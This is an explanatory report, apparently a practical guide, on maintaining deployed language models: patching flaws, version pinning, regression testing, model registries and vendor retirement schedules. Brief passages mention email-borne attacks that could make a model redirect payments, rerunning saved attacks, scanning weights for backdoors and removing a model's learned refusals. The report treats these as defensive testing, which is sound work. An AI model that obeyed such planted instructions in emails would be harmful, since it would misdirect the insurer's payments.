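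However, filtering is unlikely to solve the insurer's problem. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A model that had never seen an instruction in its training data would be useless, so the developer has to teach it which instructions to follow. Developers may also not discover that filtering has failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

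Whatever fix it chooses, the insurer should test it with new variants as well as the original attack. If the original attack worked in 12 of 200 attempts before the fix and 2 of 200 afterwards, the fix has almost certainly helped. The insurer should keep the tighter permissions even then, because the true success rate could still be about 3% and an attacker can send more than one email.

### How fixes spread, and where they stop

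Flaws are much simpler to repair centrally. When OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, customers did not have to install anything. Casper and colleagues note that the open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and remove the old one from its page, but every existing copy would keep working as before.

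The number of downloads can overstate the number of organisations at risk, because one team may download a model many times and never use it in production. Some adopters use a cloud host, which can replace the model for all its customers at once. But OpenAI has no complete list of the other adopters and can't write to them.

A corrected open-weight model helps only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. In a November 2026 framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai, Tse and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee they will. Z.ai therefore can't promise to repair GLM models already in use.

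The correction may not reach the insurer, because one stranger fine-tuned its model and another quantised it. After the developer publishes a corrected version, someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on it, someone has to quantise the result, and the insurer has to notice and install it. If each of these three steps has a 70% chance of happening, the correction reaches the insurer only about 34% of the time (0.7³). A volunteer who uploaded a model two years ago may have lost interest. If the insurer has the training examples, it can fine-tune and quantise the corrected version itself instead of waiting for others.

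Warnings can get lost along the same chain. Tse and colleagues report that when people upload modified versions, the original's restrictions on use don't reliably carry over. A note on the developer's page about a flaw could be lost in the same way. The CVE rules require a single number for products that are vulnerable because they share code, which helps people trace a flaw through conventional software. It is unclear how this rule would apply to a quantised copy that differs from its original in nearly every weight.

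Further training may have removed an inherited flaw or made it worse, so ancestry alone doesn't show that a model has it. The insurer should use its bills of materials to find models descended from the faulty one, run the attack on each, and prioritize the most exposed. A customer-facing chatbot and an internal tool for tagging photographs may share a base model but need very different responses.

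### Can adopters repair models without a vendor?

Defenders of open weights reply that adopters don't have to wait. Anyone with the weights can examine them, change them and share an improved version, whereas a commercial vendor's customer depends on the vendor. Tse and colleagues cite scholars who argue that people find and patch flaws sooner when models are open. They add that this benefit "is not automatic", because people need the skills to act on what they find and must coordinate their work.

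Outside testing led Moonshot to correct Kimi K2's template, but the template is a readable file separate from the weights. Flaws in the weights are harder to locate, because engineers can read every number in a model and still be unable to tell which ones make it obey a fraudster. Hirundo, a third party, offers a repaired Qwen3-Coder, but the evidence that the repair works comes from Hirundo.

The quickest fixes don't require access to the weights. A commercial customer without them can still restrict its application's tools, add its own filter or switch the model off. An adopter with the weights can also retrain or edit the model, and can keep an older version that the developer no longer offers. Few adopters have practice in changing weights, however, since most AI developers do no fine-tuning and most of the rest rely on outside partners, according to Menlo.

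That ability matters most when a vendor doesn't respond. If SpaceXAI ignores a report about its commercial model, customers can only limit what the model can do or stop using it. An insurer with the weights can pay a specialist to attempt a repair and can test the result itself. The insurer then has to maintain a private version. When the developer publishes the next release, the insurer has to check whether the flaw is still there and may have to pay for the repair again.

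## When should a deployed model be updated or replaced?

If the developer of the insurer's model publishes a new version with higher benchmark scores, the insurer's copy stays the same until someone installs the new files. The insurer therefore needs a rule for when to install them.

Version pinning is the usual starting point. It means fixing a deployment to one exact version, so that it changes only when the team decides to change it. The insurer should pin the exact revision of the weights and everything else that affects the answers, including the quantised file, chat template, sampling settings, serving software, instructions and guardrails. If a change causes problems, the team can restore the whole set. Restoring only the old weights would leave the old model running with instructions written for the new one.

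### A written update policy

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that adopters write down how a model must behave, test each type of risk separately, and block any update that misses a threshold. In its example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security test. The method was designed for commercial models that change without notice. It is easier to apply to an open-weight model, because the adopter can keep running the old version until the tests are finished.

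For the insurer, the policy might fit on one page:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of claims systems, with a named deputy |
| Pinned version | The exact weights, software, settings, instructions and guardrails in use |
| Reasons for a review | A new release, a reported flaw, a successful attack, a drop in quality, a change in the letters, or the end of support |
| Deadlines | Separate ones for software, guardrails and weights |
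| Tests | Claims letters, saved attacks, refusals and output format |
| Approval | The owner and a senior claims handler who did not work on the update |
| Release | A shadow test, then 5% of claims, then all of them |
| Rollback | The old set stays ready for three months, and any engineer on duty may restore it |
| Retirement | On a fixed date, the team shuts down the old set and cancels its credentials |

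Some reviews are needed because of changes the developer didn't make. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after changes to the model, the instructions, the document search or the document collection. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that new analysers or reporting formats can invalidate earlier test results. For the insurer, a new claim form could do the same, even if the model hasn't changed.

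### Separate deadlines for software, guardrails and weights

A single deadline for all updates would be too slow for security patches or too fast for new weights. The insurer might set these:

| Change | Deadline | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | One day for a critical flaw that outsiders can reach, a week for other serious flaws, a month for the rest | A short set of letters |
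| Guardrail change | A few days after a successful attack or a rise in wrongly blocked emails | Saved attacks and a large sample of honest emails |
| New weights | A decision within three months of a release, but no deadline for installing it | All of them |

For a critical software flaw, the team blocks access at once, following the emergency procedure described earlier, and the deadline applies to the patch. A patch normally leaves the model's answers almost unchanged, so a short test is enough at first. A guardrail change affects only the messages that the new filter treats differently from the old one, so the team can replay last month's emails through both filters and read only the emails they handled differently.

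New weights can change any answer, and the new model often needs new instructions. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how a team runs its tests on the new model, rewrites the instructions for the tasks that fail, and repeats this until every test passes. At the company Tursio, the first migration took a couple of months and later ones a couple of weeks. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that one request may pass through several model steps, such as a safety check and formatting, and that a team has to revalidate each one.

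The insurer also has to repeat its fine-tuning. If it trained a pair of small matrices to add to the old weights, they may have the wrong dimensions for the new ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B represents each token internally as 3,584 numbers and Qwen3-8B as 4,096. The team then has to adapt its attacks to the new model. All this work makes switching to new weights a poor way to fix an urgent problem.

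### Why a better model can be worse for a particular user

A model can improve on average and still miss many questions that its predecessor got right. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5. It correctly answered about 430 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed, but missed 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

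Losses were much smaller where the old model was reliable. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the same update lost 31 of 1,196 correct answers (2.6%). On a harder set of mathematics problems, Mistral's update from v0.2 to v0.3 gained 1.8 points overall but lost 248 of 449 correct answers (55.2%). Both Qwen models got more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. An insurer whose model summarises 90% of letters correctly should expect some losses, but fewer than these.

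Small upgrades aren't necessarily safer than large ones. *MUSCLE* (2024), an early study of errors introduced by model updates, found that smaller performance gains tended to come with more wrong answers to questions the old model had answered correctly.

The effect of an update can also depend on the instructions. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models rate how well a text answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and measured how often they gave the same rating as human assessors. They kept two sets of instructions fixed while changing the model:

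| Model | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions with a list of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.1% | 56.4% |

Moving from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 greatly improved results with one set of instructions and worsened them with the other. If an insurer uses a language model to grade summaries, and updates the grader and the summariser at the same time, it can't tell which of them caused a change in the scores.

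A new version may break the output format even if the content is no worse. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, Chishti and colleagues found that one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its output in extra data. A program that expects the old format would fail on either output. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic format checks and, where available, a mode that restricts output to the required format.

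Refusals can also change between versions. In the same trial, three models returned an empty result for one task because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 completed it. The insurer should therefore test every new version on its letters about assaults and arson.

Accuracy may also fall on one type of case while the average rises. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 did much better overall than GPT-3.5, but 14% worse on DNA analysis and 50% worse on restriction mapping (working out where enzymes cut a piece of DNA). A laboratory that needed only restriction maps might have been better off with the older model, though a drop like this can occur by chance when a category has few questions.

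Sometimes an update makes little difference. *Performance stability despite iteration* found that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 1% lower than the earlier DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 Chinese medical licensing exam, not a significant difference. In Cheng and colleagues' study of breast ultrasound reports, newer open-weight models generally scored higher, but models from the same period varied so much that the researchers advise against using release dates as a guide.

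### Comparing two versions on 400 letters

To find out what an update would do to its own work, the insurer gives both versions the same 400 letters:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 330 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 12 | 28 |

The old version gets 90% right and the new one 85.5%, a net loss of 4.5 points. As before, only the 42 letters that one version gets right and the other wrong help to decide which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the result is from an even split:

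(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7

If the two versions were equally good, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the new version is probably worse on letters like these.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating the coin-toss probability exactly. Here, 42 tosses of a fair coin give 30 or more heads about 0.4% of the time. The exact calculation matters most in borderline cases. In an example from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), the usual approximation gave a probability of 4.9%, just below the 5% level, while the exact test gave 5.4%, just above it.

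Kübler and colleagues note that some of the 42 differences may come from rounding. But rounding should cause about as many gains as losses, so it would not easily explain 30 losses and only 12 gains.

Someone should still read each of the 30 failures, because the test counts a clumsy sentence the same as a missed court deadline. With the error costs used earlier, 30 minor failures would cost €60, but if three of them were serious, the total would rise to about €1,550. This check is needed even when the update shows a net gain, since a few missed deadlines could outweigh dozens of better-written summaries. Twenty of the failures might have a single cause, such as a date format, that a line in the instructions would fix. In a few cases, the new summary may be acceptable and the grader wrong. If the team then changes the instructions, it needs new letters for the next comparison.

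Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured the effect of choosing and judging an update on the same data. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that raised the score brought no improvement on new data. For gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. The study used conventional prediction models, so the shares for language models may differ.

### When the test finds no significant loss

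A team could approve every update for which McNemar's test shows no significant loss. A stricter rule, which the insurer already uses for new installations, is to approve an update only if the loss stays within an agreed limit after allowing for the margin of error.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared two release rules in a simulation. The update was tested on 32 groups of 512 cases each, and in one group it made performance worse by slightly more than the agreed limit. A rule that accepts an update unless there is significant evidence of harm released it 99.7% of the time. A non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is within the limit, released it 2.6% of the time. This is an extreme case, because harm so close to the limit is very hard to detect. But the first rule always becomes easier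 to pass with fewer test cases.

The stricter rule needs more data. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on a public set of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because they had too few cases, even where the new model was better on average. Kotawala gives a formula for the number of cases needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level. If the versions disagree on a share d of cases, it comes to

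N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

With 42 disagreements in 400 letters, the disagreement rate d is 0.105. At that rate, the insurer would need about 400 letters to detect a difference of 4.5 percentage points and about 2,050 to detect a difference of 2 points.

### From a shadow test to full release

In a shadow test, the new version runs in the background, as the first model did during its trial. Both the old and new versions process every incoming email, but the handlers see only the old version's summaries. The test also shows how fast the new version is under a real load, but running both versions takes roughly twice the computing power.

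Experts can compare two versions of a model without checking every answer. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that two versions giving the same answer are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If they find the same court deadline in 99% of letters, the insurer knows, without checking any letters, that their accuracy on deadlines differs by at most one percentage point. In the experiments that did need human labels, labelling only disagreements took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random.

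This works for dates, amounts and types of claim, but not for whole summaries, because two summaries nearly always differ in wording. The insurer can have a program compare the key facts in each pair of summaries, and ask experts to read the letters where the facts differ and a small random sample of the rest.

A shadow version must not send emails or change payments. If it tries to use a different tool than the old version did, the test can't show what would have happened next. The test also can't show how handlers would use the new summaries, so the insurer then releases the new version for a small share of claims. The insurer should choose whole claims at random, so that the two groups are comparable and handlers don't get summaries of the same claim from both versions.

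Sending only a small share of emails to the new version limits the harm but reveals rare errors slowly. Suppose the new version makes a new kind of serious error in one email out of 1,000. If it handles 5% of 2,000 daily emails, the insurer would have to wait about 30 days for a 95% chance that the error occurs even once. A shadow test on all the emails would reach the same chance in a day and a half, though someone would still have to notice the error.

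Before the release, the insurer decides which events will trigger a rollback to the old version, such as one redirected payment or twice the usual number of corrections. A rollback can't recall emails that the new version has already sent. The old version needs security patches for as long as it remains available. Because an unmaintained fallback can give attackers a way in, the policy needs a date for retiring the old version.

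Sheng and Lu tested keeping both versions permanently and sending the 10% of requests most likely to go wrong to the old model. Only one of their three trials produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. For most adopters, that is unlikely to justify maintaining two models.

### Staying on an old version or upgrading quickly

An old version has known weaknesses, existing test results and instructions that suit it. A newer one is often better and may resist attacks that people have had months to practise on the old one. If the team puts off every upgrade, it will eventually have to change more at once.

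Migration costs limit how often upgrading makes sense. If a migration costs €40,000 and the new version saves €5,000 a month, the insurer has to use it for eight months to break even. Developers release models much faster than that. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Tse and colleagues cite its August release statement for GLM-5.3. An adopter with the insurer's costs would lose money by moving to every release.

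For most adopters, a sensible compromise is to compare the best available models once or twice a year and skip the releases in between. They should move sooner if a new version fixes a flaw they can't contain in other ways, or if the savings would cover the cost of migration within a few months.

### When the developer stops supporting a model

A downloaded model keeps working after its developer stops supporting it, whereas a commercial vendor can switch an old model off. Open-weight models have no standard support period. Common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 provide the files as is and don't oblige the developer to fix anything or announce when support will end. Unless the developer has promised otherwise, the insurer should assume that any repair will come only as a newer model.

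The more immediate problem is that a later version of the serving software may drop support for an old model design, and the insurer would then have to choose between its model and the latest security fixes. A cloud host may stop offering the model, and the developer may remove it from Hugging Face, so the insurer should keep its own copy of the files. Cooley advises adopters to make contingency plans for changes in a model's availability and licence terms.

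Some adopters can buy packaged serving software with support, for example from Red Hat or NVIDIA. Before signing, the insurer should ask whether the contract covers only security fixes or also guarantees that later versions will run its model, and for how long. It should also ask who would repair a flaw in the weights, since a contract may well exclude that. If nobody will guarantee that patched software will keep running the old model, the insurer should start testing a replacement while the old model is still safe to use.

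## How do registries and evaluations compare with those for commercial models?

An organisation must know where it uses a model before it can act on a warning about the model or the end of its support. A model registry records which model versions exist, where they came from and what staff may use them for. The insurer may depend on a public hub such as Hugging Face, a cloud catalogue such as Microsoft Foundry or Amazon Bedrock, and an internal registry.

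| | Public hub | Cloud catalogue | Internal registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Model files, the history of changes, the publisher's description and licence | Versions on offer, terms, limits and retirement dates | Versions in use, settings, test results, permitted uses and owners |
| Checks | Malware, dangerous file formats, exposed passwords | Varies; Microsoft scans prominent models for malware | Whatever the insurer decides to test |
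| Leaves out | Whether the description is true, and how well the model does a particular job | Usually the host's exact software and settings | Anything that staff forget to enter |

### Branches and commits on a public hub

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed with Git, the program that most software developers use to track changes. Whenever the publisher changes something, Git records a commit, a snapshot of the whole repository. Git calculates the commit's identifier, a string of 40 letters and digits, from the contents of the snapshot and the identifier of the commit before it. Weight files are too large for Git itself, so the snapshot contains their SHA-256 hashes instead. If the publisher changes any file, the new commit has a different identifier.

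A branch is a name that points to a commit. The default branch, `main`, moves to the newest commit each time the publisher adds one. If the insurer's server downloads `main` in March and again after a restart in June, it may run two different models under the same name. A publisher can also move a tag such as "v1.0", though this is less common. The commit identifier always refers to the same files.

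An adopter that follows `main` receives repairs automatically, as it would have with Moonshot's correction to Kimi K2's chat template. But it also receives any harmful change without having tested it first.

A commit identifier doesn't guarantee that the files will stay available, because the owner can delete the repository or erase its history. It also doesn't show who made the change, whereas a signature does.

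Hugging Face doesn't impose a version numbering system. Publishers may put new weights in a new repository with a new name or replace the files in the old one.

Publishers also decide how much to document. Casper and colleagues found it hard to compare attempts to filter harmful material out of training data because model cards, the descriptions published with models, often omit how much data the developer removed. Licence restrictions don't reliably carry over to modified versions, so the insurer should also check the original model's licence terms.

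### What a cloud catalogue records

The *Claude Sonnet 4.6* entry in Amazon Web Services' Bedrock catalogue gives the model's launch date, licence terms, lifecycle state, knowledge cutoff, context window (1 million tokens) and output limit (64,000 tokens). The insurer can tell from these limits whether a long claim file would fit, but not whether the model would summarise it well. The entry refers readers to a separate card for performance.

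The same model can have different retirement dates on different services. In June 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement from Foundry on 14 October 2026, while OpenAI plans to shut it down on its service on 14 January 2027. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the base model, but in May Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until 14 October 2027. The insurer's registry therefore has to record the service as well as the model.

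Even the status labels can mislead, because Microsoft uses "deprecated" in two ways. In its documentation, the word describes a model that existing customers can still use, but in the data its programming interface returns, "Deprecated" means that the model no longer works. If the insurer imports these labels into its registry automatically, it needs to translate them first.

A provider can also close an entire catalogue. On 1 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that GitHub Models would shut down for all customers on 30 July. It scheduled two short interruptions, on 16 and 23 July, during which requests would fail. Such interruptions can reveal forgotten applications, but an organisation with a complete registry could find those applications by searching the registry's source field.

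### A sample internal entry

The insurer's registry can start as a spreadsheet. The table shows one entry for an open-weight model that the insurer runs itself and one for a commercial model. Both models and the commercial model's earliest retirement date are real, but the hashes, test results and other dates are fictitious.

| Field | Open-weight model | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | gpt-oss-120b, commit 5f0c…91ab | claude-sonnet-5-5 |
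| Source | OpenAI's page on Hugging Face; verified copy in internal storage | Anthropic's own online service |
| Hash | SHA-256 of every file, beginning with 9c41…e7d2 | **Cannot fill** |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Vendor's commercial terms, with the date of the version accepted |
| Weight precision | 4-bit, as released | **Cannot verify** |
| Serving software and template | vLLM 0.30.0; developer's template, with its own hash | **Cannot fill** |
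| Settings | Instructions v12; temperature 1.0; top-p 1.0; medium reasoning | Instructions v14; output limit; **no control over temperature or top-p** |
| Guardrails | Insurer's filter v7 | Insurer's filter v7; **version of vendor's filters unknown** |
| Tests, 3 November 2026 | 90% of 400 letters correct; 0 of 300 attacks succeeded | 92% of the same letters correct; 0 of 300 attacks succeeded |
| Approved uses | Summaries for claims handlers; no payments | Summaries for claims handlers; no payments |
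| Owner | Head of claims systems | Head of claims systems |
| Review date | 3 May 2027 | 3 May 2027; retirement no sooner than 28 September 2027 |
| Fallback | Previous version, with all its settings | gpt-oss-120b, as in the other entry |

A buyer of a commercial model never receives the model file, so it can't calculate a hash to check against one the vendor might publish. It also can't see which serving program or chat template the vendor uses.

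According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts the sampling settings temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on how many tokens the software chooses among), and returns an error if a request includes any of them. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. A buyer that used a low temperature to get more consistent summaries would have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests.

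The buyer can record dated test results, the vendor's announcements and the model name returned with each answer in place of the missing fields. A nightly test on the same 50 letters may show that something has changed, but not what it was. The open-weight entry instead lacks a support contact and a date until which someone has promised repairs.

The complete entry is useful only if it matches the running system. A script on the insurer's server can calculate the hashes at start-up and block any file whose hash differs from the registry. For the commercial model, a script can at least check that every application requests the approved identifier. Anthropic also gives customers a usage report by model and API key, which can reveal an application that nobody registered.

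### Names that stay fixed and names that move

A commercial buyer can pin a version only through the model name it sends to the vendor. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the model behind each identifier stays the same for as long as the identifier exists. The promise excludes convenience aliases, which are shorter names that the service accepts for some earlier models.

The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic's older identifiers end in a date, such as `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, and `claude-opus-4-5` is an alias for the same model. Since the 4.6 generation, full identifiers have no date, so `claude-opus-4-6` looks like an alias but is a pinned version. OpenAI still uses dated names for some models, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, which are separate versions of GPT-4o.

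Aliases that contain the word "latest" are designed to change which model they point to. In July 2026, Google said it would give two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind `gemini-flash-latest`. It recommended that most production applications name a specific stable model, but it promised only that stable models "usually don't change". Gemini 3.1 Pro was then available only as a preview, so buyers who wanted it had to accept that Google could withdraw it with two weeks' notice.

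On Microsoft Foundry, customers can set a standard deployment to upgrade when Microsoft selects a new default version, to upgrade only when the current version retires, or never to upgrade and to stop working at retirement. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. If the insurer has a tested fallback, it should prefer a deployment that stops, because people will notice a failed application at once but may not notice new kinds of error in plausible summaries from an untested model.

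Microsoft also promises that the weights of generally available models are fixed and that security patches to the software running them don't affect their output. Customers can't check this directly. Azure earlier ran gpt-oss-120b on old serving software that ignored the requested reasoning effort, which shows why a buyer should run regression tests even if the model's name stays the same.

### Notice before retirement

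The periods below come from the providers' own documentation, which they can change.

| Provider | Notice | Exceptions and conditions | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants | Possibly 2 weeks for previews; less for any model if safety or compliance requires it | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Bedrock and Google's own service set separate dates | December 2026 |
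| Google | At least 2 weeks for previews | Same notice for a change behind a "latest" name | July 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Reminder at least 60 days before retirement, which is normally 18 months after launch | At least 30 days for previews; less in a security or compliance emergency | May 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Applies to models launched since 7 September 2026 | November 2026 |

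These notice periods have sometimes become shorter. An August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* set a minimum of six months and promised that each model would be available for at least a year from launch. That same month, Anthropic gave 76 days' notice for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its notices in 2026 have been close to the new minimum. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 60 days later, on 22 January 2027.

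OpenAI's list of retirements also contains an unexplained exception to its general minimum of six months' notice. The company announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown date. A buyer should therefore compare the published minimum with the notice customers have actually received.

Sixty days may be too short for the insurer. If rewriting the instructions and repeating the tests takes six weeks, and the shadow test and gradual release take three more, the insurer needs 63 days, even starting on the day of the announcement. It can save time by testing a likely replacement before the vendor sets a date.

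The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol for customers who had to leave GPT-5 by 11 December. By November, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Customers who had already moved to GPT-5.6 Sol didn't necessarily have to move again, but they had tested a model that was no longer the vendor's first choice. Microsoft names an official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers migrate.

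According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, existing customers may lose access to a retiring model after 15 days of inactivity, which is a problem for anyone who keeps an old version for emergencies. If the insurer leaves its old version unused for three months, as its rollback policy requires, that version may be unavailable when the insurer needs it. The insurer could send the old model a few test letters every week to keep it active and confirm that the fallback still works.

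AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees at least 12 months on Bedrock for models launched before 7 September 2026. Amazon promises less for newer models, and buyers have to check the date and notice period in each catalogue entry.

Fine-tuning makes a buyer more dependent on the vendor's schedule. OpenAI has already closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers and will stop existing customers from starting new jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. An insurer that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's service would lose its custom model on 14 January and could no longer train a replacement there. With an open-weight model, it could repeat the training on another base model whenever it chose.

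A commercial model may sometimes be available after it is retired, but that possibility is no substitute for a tested fallback. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, but has given no date.

### The June 2026 suspension

Notice periods don't cover every interruption. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had been on the market for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models were unaffected.

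The order applied only to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in the report that prompted the order. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but customers lost access whichever side was right.

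The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had no fixed date for regaining access. If the insurer had relied on Fable 5 for 2,000 emails a day with no fallback, its handlers would have had to read 38,000 emails, which is about 1,270 hours of work at two minutes each.

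The shutdown came three days after launch, when few businesses can have depended on either model, so it was probably much less disruptive than it would have been with an established model. A business running an open-weight model on its own machines wouldn't have faced this kind of shutdown, though one using a cloud host might have.

Fable 5 returned under the same name but with the additional filter described earlier. The filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. A software company that tested Fable 5 on 10 June and again on 2 July could therefore have received some answers from a different model, even though it requested `claude-fable-5` both times.

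The sample entry needs a separate field for the vendor's filters because Anthropic's promise that an identifier always refers to the same model doesn't cover the filters around it. The buyer should log each notice that a filter blocked a request, along with the model that produced the answer. It can then count the blocked requests and include them in its test scores.

Safeguards may also change how a vendor handles data. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Before adopting the model, an insurer that handles medical details would have to check whether it could accept this requirement, and record the retention period in its registry.

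### Testing with and without the weights

An adopter with the weights can rerun an old test on the same system. Suppose the insurer's commercial model summarises 360 of 400 letters correctly in March, but only 344 of the same letters in June. Some variation is normal because the model's output is partly random. If the model always summarises 320 letters correctly and gets each of the other 80 right half the time, the standard deviation of the total is √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.5 letters. The 95% margin for the difference between two runs is then about 12 letters (1.96 × √2 × 4.5), so a drop of 16 suggests something has changed.

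If the insurer used the same instructions and software in both months, the change was probably on the vendor's side. But the insurer can't restore the March service to confirm this, or find out whether the vendor changed a filter, the serving software or something else. With an open-weight model, it could reinstall the March setup and change one component at a time until the drop reappeared.

The weights also allow tests that no outside user of a service can perform. A specialist can scan them for backdoors, record the model's internal activity as it reads a hidden instruction, or remove its learned refusals to see what it could do without them. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced of its time. Most insurers don't employ anyone who could do this work, though they benefit when researchers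 publish the results. Insurers probably gain more from being able to repeat a test.

Testing through a commercial service is easier and avoids some mistakes. The vendor has already chosen the template, precision and serving software, so the buyer tests the same system it will use. CAISI had to rule out errors in its own installation of GLM-5.2, but it didn't have to do this for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it tested them through online services.

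The buyer should keep its test cases and graders outside the vendor's platform. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that its evaluation platform would become read-only on 31 October and close on 30 November, and directed customers to another tool, Promptfoo. A team that had stored its only copy of 400 graded letters there could have lost its way to check GPT-5's replacement less than two weeks before GPT-5 shut down.

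### Safeguards on and off

CAISI left the vendors' filters on when it tested the commercial models for security and resistance to misuse. It measured capability using versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview without the filters. GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either case. All the models kept the refusals learned in training.

| Purpose of the test | Commercial models | GLM-5.2 |
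|---|---|---|
| Capability | Vendor's filters off | No added filters |
| Security and misuse | Vendor's filters on | No added filters |

Both choices are reasonable. Filters would interrupt a test of hacking ability, so the score would reflect what they blocked instead of what the model could do. A security test without filters would underestimate the protection customers get.

But Opus 4.8's capability scores come from the unfiltered version and its security scores from the filtered one, so a buyer who combines them is judging a system that ordinary customers can't use. GLM-5.2's results can be read together because an adopter could run the model in the state that was tested. The difference is greatest for work close to hacking, because a filter against cyberattacks would rarely affect a task like summarizing a report of a burst pipe.

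Most buyers can't repeat CAISI's capability tests on commercial models because they can access only the public system, which has filters. Testing that system is usually enough for the insurer's decision, since the insurer would be using it too.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Comparing two models requires a different set-up from comparing two products. To compare the models, a tester should remove the outside filters from both or put the same filter in front of both, though neither is fully possible if the vendor's own filter stays on. To compare the products, the tester should run each with the protection it would have in use.

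Suppose attacks succeed 6% of the time on the insurer's open-weight model and 1% of the time on a commercial model with its vendor's filters. If the insurer's own guardrail lowers the open-weight model's rate to 1%, the two products are equally resistant to these attacks, though the models without these protections may still differ greatly. The insurer should then test the commercial model with the same guardrail, since it would probably deploy the model that way, and compare refusals of honest emails as well as successful attacks.

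Both systems should get the same cases, tools, number of attempts and graders. A prompt written for one model may suit another badly, so it is fairer to spend the same time improving the instructions for each, using the same practice letters, than to give both identical instructions. Testers should also put equal effort into attacking each model. If they spend three days adapting attacks to the open-weight model but run only standard attacks on the commercial one, they will make the open-weight model look worse.

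For tasks with many steps, the computing budget also matters. CAISI used the same agent program for the models and limited each attempt on PortBench, its private programming test, to 1 million weighted tokens. It calculated these as

output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

An agent sends much of its earlier conversation back to the model at every step, so total input counts the same text many times. If a run outputs 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million unique tokens, or 20 million counting repetitions, it uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, which is just within the budget.

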